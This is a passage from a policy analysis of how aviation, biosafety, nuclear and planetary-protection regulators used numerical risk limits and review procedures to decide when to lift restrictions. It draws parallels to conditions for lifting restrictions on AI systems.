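| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

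The word "about" gives manufacturers some leeway because component failure rates are imprecise. For the two most severe categories, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. The top category covers any failure that kills two or more people, so the same limit applies whether two people die or 400. The scale therefore does not help set a limit for an accident that kills millions.

A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. A calculated probability below one in a billion does not override experience that suggests a failure condition can happen. The FAA also states that its probability values are not its goals for the accident rate.

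The calculation leaves out pilots' mistakes because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate their probability. Instead, specialists judge whether pilots would recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the pilots' response as successful, a rule that later mattered a great deal for the 737 MAX.

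### Why testing cannot confirm it

A system that fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour has a probability of e^(−*pT*) of running for *T* hours without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*pT*) equal to 0.05 gives *T* = 2.996/*p*, or about 3/*p*.

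Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA published a related calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

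Engineers avoid this problem for hardware by testing components separately and combining the results in fault trees, as nuclear analysts do. Testers can measure a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours within months. If three independent components each have that rate, all three fail in the same hour only about once per billion hours. Engineers can reasonably assume that random hardware faults are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies.

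Software fails when an input triggers a programming error that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineers cannot build in a safety margin the way bridge builders use a thicker beam, because a program can work under heavy load and still fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

### Two ways around the problem that fall short

Developers normally correct errors as they find them, so they might try to predict future reliability from past improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data on six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from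 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing becomes less productive as it continues because developers tend to find the most frequent errors first. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The other approach applies the redundancy used in hardware to software. Three teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the computer follows the majority. If each program fails once per million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run about three times per trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours.

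The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, and experiments have contradicted this. In the best-known study, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers are likely to make mistakes on the same ones.

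A longer test might not reveal joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at three per 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

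The same mathematics implies that systems that act rarely need much less testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, compared with over a million years for one with ten inputs a second. An AI system that makes a few consequential decisions a year might also need less testing time, but testers would need realistic versions of those decisions and a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right.

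### Certification by rigour

Aviation authorities decided not to assign software a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini report that the group that wrote the software standard, DO-178, had tried to develop numerical requirements but did not trust the available methods enough to rely on their results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard with a similar conclusion about predictions based on a program's structure or its rate of detected defects.

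The FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in a system's requirements, design and code. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the process has to be. Under DO-178, developers of the most critical software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. They must also show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

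This is evidence that the developers worked carefully, and it probably reduces errors, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities demand a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove it, accept a method too weak to show it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people on opposite sides supported their argument. Some engineers used it to defend DO-178, since demanding proof of the impossible would be pointless. Others wanted stricter practices but opposed using probabilities, which they thought would waste resources and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer probabilities. They think the public should know before a flight control system enters service if the evidence gives little confidence that it meets its target.

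Another solution is to rely less on the software. In 1991, Britain's nuclear regulator drafted guidance that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails less than once per 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. For AI, this would mean basing a condition for lifting a restriction partly on safeguards outside the model, provided they don't fail for the same reasons as the model.

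### How far experience and prior evidence help

Manufacturers usually have records of earlier aircraft, and they can add up the flight hours of every aircraft of the same model in service. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 3 billion hours in a century. Some complex products have proved very reliable over long combined operation. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

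Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strongly such evidence supports a claim of reliability. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Someone with no prior view who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To consider another million hours likely after a 1,000-hour test, a person would have to have believed almost the same thing before the test.

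A strong prior belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Suppose a development method has produced ten products, all reliable enough. Starting from no prior view, the chance that the next one will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That is useful but far below the confidence aviation requires. It also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives a better result than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement is not dramatic.

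By 2011, computers were fast enough to simulate far more testing, and the main doubt was whether the simulation was realistic and its automatic checks could detect a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in estimating the probability that a program has no faults at all. If a mathematical proof and other evidence justify 99% confidence that it has none, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. That is lower than the 10% chance for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since a nuclear shutdown program of a few lines is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

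The FAA allows one form of relaxation that resembles a condition for lifting AI restrictions. If a system is new and data are scarce, the manufacturer builds extra caution into the analysis, for example through frequent inspections. Data from service can later justify longer intervals between inspections. This works because the aircraft can fly safely under the stricter rules while the evidence accumulates.

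AI developers could collect operating hours much faster than airlines. A million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But identical copies that receive similar requests are not independent trials, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the version that ran those hours. Months of ordinary use also provide little evidence about the rare circumstances in which a catastrophe might occur.

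### The 737 MAX and the estimate of 15 crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had given the MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

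Under the FAA (1988) guidance that applied when Boeing designed the MAX, a single failure should not prevent safe flight and landing. But Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of this kind, so it rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. Under that rating, the limit was one in 100,000 per hour instead of one in a billion, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Boeing for not testing how pilots would react when the same faulty sensor also set off several other alarms.

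MCAS did what its designers had specified. The mistake was in the specification and in the assumption about pilots, so better software testing would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In early December, its staff estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

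Rough arithmetic suggests why the FAA might have considered this tolerable for a short time. If the fleet eventually had 4,500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, it would fly about 400 million hours in total. Fifteen accidents would mean one per 27 million hours, nearly 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. But only about 350 aircraft were in service at the time. In the three months after the estimate, they would have flown about 260,000 hours, with a 1% chance of another crash.

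On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. It is more plausible that the FAA's estimate was much too low than that the agency had been very unlucky. The first crash had come before the fleet had flown a million hours, so a rate of one crash per 27 million hours was credible only if the new instructions enabled almost every crew to cope. By the FAA's own account of its methods, nobody can reliably estimate how likely crews are to do so.

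China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA said on March 12 that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13 because satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a similarity with the Lion Air accident. A risk estimate had been available for three months, but the FAA based its decision on this new evidence.

### The conditions for return

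The FAA lifted its grounding order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. In Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, it required airlines to do the following before an aircraft could carry passengers again:

- install new flight control software, which compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once per event and leaves pilots able to overpower it
- install new display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree
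- reroute wiring that controls the horizontal tail
- add revised emergency procedures to the flight manual
- test the sensors and complete a flight without passengers

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator.

An inspector could check each of these conditions on an individual aircraft, and none of them is a probability. The one-in-a-billion limit still had an indirect role, because the revised systems had to comply with the ordinary certification rules. But the FAA's decision to lift the grounding was not based on an estimated accident rate falling below a threshold. A 2019 international review of the original certification and a House committee's final report in 2020 criticised the assumptions about pilots and the FAA's incomplete knowledge of MCAS, but neither made the aircraft's return depend on a risk figure.

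The dispute over the wiring illustrates the limits of operating experience. The FAA was concerned that a short circuit between two bundles of wires could move the tail without a pilot command. Boeing argued in early 2020 that the previous generation of 737s had the same layout and had flown 205 million hours without such a fault. By the 3/*p* rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 68 million hours, a bound about 15 times the limit. The FAA insisted that the wiring be changed.

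A list of repairs is easier to verify than a probability, but it covers only known problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The 2020 conditions for the MAX's return to service covered its design and pilot training, but not manufacturing mistakes.

### Other countries decide for themselves

Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's assessment of American aircraft, but they were less willing to in 2020. Brazil approved the MAX a week after the FAA, and a Brazilian airline was the first to resume commercial flights, in December. Canada and the European Union made their own test flights and waited until January 2021 to approve it. Both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by cutting its power, which the FAA's procedures did not include. The European regulator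 also temporarily prohibited certain high-precision landings.

China took longer. Its regulator wanted approved design changes, adequate pilot training, and clear findings from the accident investigations. It issued its own directive in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed MAX passenger flights in January 2023, more than two years after the FAA's decision. All these authorities assessed the same aircraft and largely the same repairs without having to agree on an acceptable probability of a crash.

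A government that distrusted the FAA's decision could keep the MAX out of its airspace. It would have no comparable protection from a dangerous AI system approved by another country, since the harm could cross its borders even if it had not approved the system itself. If an AI agreement let each party decide when to end its own restrictions, the most lenient party's decision would therefore expose all the others to risk.

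## The US pause on gain-of-function research and the attempt to quantify its risk

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous and promised a formal study of the risks before deciding what to do next. The pause is therefore one of the closest precedents for a research restriction that ends after a risk assessment. Virologists had no numerical safety target when it began, unlike reactors and airliners, which had such targets long before regulators had to decide when to let them return to service.

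### The experiments and the pause

Around 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu by 2011 had died, but the virus rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread more easily, so that health authorities could watch for them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered H5N1 through genetic engineering, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined it with an H1N1 flu virus. Both teams had US funding. Fouchier's virus spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human flu. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

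The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked the teams to delay publication because terrorists might copy the methods. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the US government began its pause on October 17, 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories. In two of these failures, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) passed on anthrax bacteria and a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, believing both to be harmless or much less dangerous than they were. The pause stopped new funding for projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the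 air. Officials asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, after taking advice from the NSABB and the National Academies. Officials wanted a risk assessment to inform that policy, but they did not name a level of risk at which the research could resume.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Within weeks of the pause, two of its supporters, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), published an estimate of the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They started from four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of American work with dangerous pathogens, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Based on published models, they put the chance that an infected worker starts a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory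 starts a pandemic in a given year.

They also estimated how many people such a pandemic would kill. They assumed that the new virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics did, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like an error, since their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their lowest estimate of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

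In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier adjusted the same infection records for the precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection there would spread to other people far less often than once every 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

Fouchier calculated the risk per person, while Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated it per laboratory. Ten people had access to Fouchier's facility, so his figures have to be multiplied by ten to be compared with theirs.

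| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Both together, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million at both ends of the range. If the government had set a limit between one in 10,000 and one in 33 billion a year, the experiments would have been allowed under Fouchier's figures but banned under Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

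### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The product of Fouchier's eight adjustments accounts for the whole difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed all eight in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections was viral, so he counts "less than one" | 4 | Seeing no infections does not show that the rate is that low |
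| He counts people with access, ten in his laboratory against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Some people with access spend little time inside |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | The infection records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The records already include prompt treatment too |
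| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure, and infections can go unnoticed |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to predict spread in people |

The reply to the first adjustment uses the same statistical rule as aircraft testing. Even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is three quarters of the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

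The three round numbers matter most. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions work, and he assumed a factor of at least ten. Multiplied by the two factors of 100, that gives 100,000.

Fouchier also multiplied the factors as though the precautions fail independently, a mistake a reactor analyst might make with two pumps in the same room. Quarantine and drugs given after an exposure both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. His factors for the two multiply to 500, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, together they can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. Neither would help if a mislabelled sample infected somebody in another building, and the CDC's mistakes had shown how easily a sample can leave the laboratory that is prepared for it.

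An estimate as low as one in 33 billion is also very sensitive to doubts about the model. If someone gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure a one-in-a-million chance of being right, they have to put the yearly risk at one in 10 billion or more, which is three times Fouchier's highest figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more credible but not well established. They listed reasons it could be too high, such as the better equipment in laboratories like Fouchier's, or too low, such as weaker safety standards in other countries. Their second set of data came from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work, a rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time staff would have a 0.5% to 6% chance of starting a pandemic each year, about 50 times their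 main estimate.

Fouchier pointed out that nobody had recorded an infection during a decade of flu transmission studies. But even if a dozen laboratories had done such work throughout, a lack of infections in those 120 laboratory-years would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.5% per laboratory per year. More telling evidence comes from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), which notes that American laboratories had 11 infections of all kinds from 2004 to 2010 and that none spread to a second person. But none of those 11 involved a virus, let alone one that spreads as easily as flu.

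One disputed input is how well flu transmission in ferrets predicts transmission in humans. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates of transmission and found that results in ferrets explain 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in humans. Ferret experiments are therefore informative but far from fully reliable. This hardly affects the dispute over the risk estimates, because the adjustment for ferrets changes them by only a factor of two.

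Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are also dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, and they still considered this lower risk exceptionally high. The benefits would also shrink, because health authorities that used the experiments to identify threatening viruses would choose the wrong one at least three times out of four. Fouchier rejected this reasoning and argued that researchers can learn about airborne spread in general from ferrets, just as immunologists learn from mice.

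### What Gryphon could estimate

The government wanted an assessment from people outside the dispute. In March 2015, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis company in Maryland, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon's analysts used fault trees to model how a virus might escape a laboratory, and simulated whether the first infections would grow into a local outbreak and a pandemic. They filled gaps in the published data by interviewing laboratory staff and safety specialists. Fouchier and Inglesby sat on the panel that discussed the results at an NSABB meeting.

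*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the assessment as comparative. Gryphon mainly estimated how much riskier it would be to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. It also compared laboratory infections across pathogens, using seasonal flu as the reference.

| Pathogen | Usual biosafety level | Infections relative to seasonal flu |
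|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43, mostly infections of wild birds |
| SARS virus | 3 | 0.03 |
| MERS virus | 3 | 0.01 |

Comparisons like these are easier because many unknowns cancel out. If technicians make twice as many mistakes as Gryphon assumed, infections with each virus rise, but the ratio between them may barely change. Casagrande considered it impossible to convert faster spread between ferrets into a specific rate of spread in a human city, so Gryphon calculated results for a range of rates.

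The most dangerous combination of traits was the ability of a flu virus to spread like a pandemic strain and kill at least 5% of the people it infects. A virus with both traits would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain known at the time. Gryphon concluded that every other combination it considered would be less risky than the natural 1918 strain, which killed tens of millions of people. Scientists had reconstructed that strain in 2005 and already worked with it. The comparison could show that a new experiment was no riskier than this work, but not that the existing risk was tolerable. An AI agreement that allowed any system "no riskier than those already in use" would also leave open whether the existing risk was tolerable.

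Gryphon also produced absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this kind of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, or between one in 50,000 and one in 1,000. Although the range is 50-fold, even its low end is thousands of times higher than Fouchier's highest figure, which would mean one escape in about 330 million years across 100 laboratories. Gryphon's lowest estimate is also lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of one in 10,000 or more, which is for a single laboratory rather than the whole country.

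These figures cover only accidents. Gryphon calculated that if someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would be as high as from accidents. A limit on accident risk alone might therefore have left out half the total risk. Because of its finding, Gryphon recommended giving theft and sabotage as much attention as safety.

The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals in 2017. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

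### A review procedure instead of a limit

The NSABB completed its recommendations in May 2016. It found that most gain-of-function studies needed no additional oversight, but that a small number could create a pandemic virus and deserved special review. On December 19, 2017, NIH lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review procedure similar to the one the NSABB had recommended.

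Under the new framework, a panel of federal officials and experts reviewed each proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before HHS decided whether to fund it. Among other things, they asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. None of the criteria was numerical, so reviewers could approve a project without stating how likely they thought an escape was.

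There was a reasonable case for not setting a numerical limit. The risk depends on the virus, the modification and the laboratory, and Gryphon's work had shown how little anyone could say about the absolute risk. A limit would have required an estimate for every project, probably from scientists with as much at stake as Fouchier. It would also have ignored the benefits. Gryphon had concluded, for instance, that adapting coronaviruses to new animals was essential for creating the laboratory animals with human-like disease that researchers need to test drugs and vaccines. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, defended the research as important for preparing for natural threats.

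Critics thought HHS had given up too much. Lipsitch said the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics and risked causing one by accident. In early 2019, the press revealed that HHS had approved new experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the government had published neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office criticised HHS for not explaining when a project is "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the phrase that determined which proposals went to review.

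The critics' argument is strongest on transparency. HHS could have required a published risk estimate for each project without making approval depend on it, much as the NRC weighs core damage frequencies alongside other evidence. Outsiders could then have checked the assumptions, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did with Fouchier's, and seen whether reviewers treated similar risks alike.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

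On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." NIH carried out the suspension through notices to researchers in May and June, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order also asked for a new policy within 120 days, but that policy was more than ten months late.

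*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) permanently bars federal funding for a category of dangerous research and replaces the 2017 guidance and its 2024 successor. Research falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as better transmission or resistance to treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. If experts expect only "a non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome, an independent board must review the project first. This threshold excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for either phrase, although the government describes it as a move from lists of pathogens to a "risk-based approach".

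The suspension of borderline projects continues until funding agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. Like the 2014 pause, it ends once a procedure is in place. As of early October 2026, neither deadline had passed. The board was due to be set up by October 18, and the agencies' guidance to research institutions was due by November 17.

Scientists disagree about the policy, as they did about the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the categories so broad that they will hinder the response to outbreaks, and would prefer spending on safer facilities and training. In August, the virologist Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who in the 1970s had tested Starr's ideas about acceptable risk, defended gain-of-function research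 in a newspaper commentary. Wain-Hobson (2026) replied in *Headwinds and harm*, accusing them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind and asking for one example of the dangerous kind having helped develop a test, drug or vaccine.

The policy's wording will matter a great deal when reviewers apply it, and RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective, clearly defined criteria for the banned category. Even with better definitions, the policy would be far from a numerical risk limit, because the ban depends mainly on what a virus could do after an experiment and much less on how likely it is to escape. The equivalent in AI policy would be a capability threshold. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, expects the ban to rule out experiments like Fouchier's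 and Kawaoka's. If he is right, a laboratory cannot get federal funding for such experiments by showing that its cabinets are airtight and its staff vaccinated, and the government does not have to decide whether an escape would happen once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion.

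## Risk numbers in international agreements

An AI agreement would need several governments to accept the same condition for lifting restrictions, whereas the United States could pause virus research, resume it and then ban part of it without asking any other country. Finke found no treaty that ends once a hazard meets set criteria, but governments and their scientific advisers have tried to agree on numbers for reactor accidents, the contamination of other planets, and whaling.

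### Reactor safety: a common figure that binds nobody

Nearly every country with nuclear power plants belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Its parties must regulate their plants and report on them to one another, but the convention sets no limit on core damage or radioactive releases. Its preamble places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over a plant. Jankowitsch and Flakus, both on the IAEA's staff, wrote in 1994 that safe nuclear energy remained "essentially a national responsibility".

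After Chernobyl, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, drew up safety principles for all countries, and it revised them a decade later. The revised text, the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), known as INSAG-12, gives a common target of less than one severe core damage accident per 10,000 years of operation for existing plants, and one per 100,000 for future plants. Good accident management could make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage. The targets are advice from experts, because the IAEA had not asked member states for comments and its board had not adopted the text, as Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, explained in the foreword.

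Countries have chosen their own risk figures. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. A selection of the figures, per reactor-year, shows the range.

| Country | Core damage | Large release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases) | Objectives |
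| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Objectives |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new | 1 in 100,000 for existing plants, 1 in a million for new | Limits |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | Objectives for existing plants, limits for new |
| India | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million (early releases) | Listed as limits, used as indicative figures |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | "Practically eliminated" for new plants | Limits |
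| Belgium, Germany, Spain | None | None | – |

The strictest figures are a hundred times lower than the most lenient, but a lower figure does not always mean a safer plant, because the figures cover different events. Japan and Finland count releases of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, while Czech operators count the escape of more than 1% of the caesium within ten hours of fuel damage. France does not define the "unacceptable consequences" it wants to avoid. India's release figure covers only faults inside the plant at full power, so it leaves out earthquakes and floods.

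National rules for loosening requirements also differ. Suppose an operator requests a change that would raise a reactor's core damage frequency by 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC would class the increase as very small and normally consider the request. The same increase is five times the Swiss and Slovenian limits, and Hungary allows no increase.

China, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and South Korea all use the same two core damage figures as INSAG-12. This suggests that countries can adopt an advisory number without a treaty, although the figure of one in 10,000 was already familiar from American practice. Germany and Belgium run or have run large nuclear programmes without any such number.

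### Why the Swiss amendment failed

In December 2013, after Fukushima, Switzerland tried to make the convention stricter by proposing a new paragraph on the design and construction of plants, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). The paragraph would have set the objectives of preventing accidents and limiting any release that contaminates land for a long time. It contained no numerical limit, although Swiss law limits the probability of core damage at existing plants to one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

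The dispute was about old reactors, because the amendment would have put pressure on governments to bring existing plants up to the standard of new ones (Dahl, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). Russia and Canada signalled their opposition, and the United States lobbied against the change. Hibbs (2015) explains that countries with older reactors, above all the United States, feared that they would have to close plants. Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments (The Japan Times, 2015).

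On February 9, 2015, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The IAEA reported that the conference's president had proposed it when he saw that the Swiss text could not win consensus. The declaration has similar aims for new plants and asks for reasonably practicable improvements to old ones, but it is not binding and has no numerical limit. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said that the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved.

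Governments refused a duty that would have imposed costs on plants they already owned. The Swiss text contained no numbers, so its rejection does not show that governments refuse to be bound by them. The United States might have found a limit of one in 10,000 easier to accept than the Swiss wording, because the NRC already used that figure as a benchmark, but such a limit would have changed very little. In negotiations over AI, the countries with the largest AI industries would be in the position the United States was in, with the most to lose from a strict limit and enough influence to prevent one.

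### Planetary protection: a probability and its weakest input

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar gap. Article IX requires states to explore other worlds without causing "harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes on Earth from extraterrestrial material. The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination or set a tolerable probability. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a policy to help states comply, which COSPAR (2026) describes as voluntary and not legally binding.

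COSPAR set its first risk numbers before the treaty existed. *COSPAR Policy Development Process*, a presentation by Stabekis (2017), quotes its decisions. In 1964, COSPAR wanted the probability that a lander carried even one living organism to be below one in 10,000. In 1969, it set a limit of one in 1,000 on the probability that anyone would contaminate a given planet during the "period of biological exploration", when scientists would be searching for life there. COSPAR assumed that this period would last 20 years and include 100 missions, so an equal split would have given each mission a limit of one in 100,000.

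COSPAR divided the total risk it allowed among different countries, as an AI agreement with a limit on total risk would also have to do. But COSPAR had only a few space agencies to deal with, and it guessed the number of missions.

To find the probability of contamination, mission planners multiplied six quantities, which the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) sets out:

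1. the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation
2. the fraction that remains after sterilisation
3. the chance that an organism survives the flight
4. the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface
5. the chance that the organism gets out of the spacecraft
6. the chance that it then grows on Mars

In an invented example, a lander carries 300,000 organisms. One in ten survives the flight, and one in ten of those gets out, so an unsterilised lander releases 3,000. The result then depends on the last quantity.

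| Chance that a released organism grows | Chance of contamination without sterilisation | Reduction needed to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million | None |
| 1 in a million | 3 in 1,000 | 300-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000-fold |

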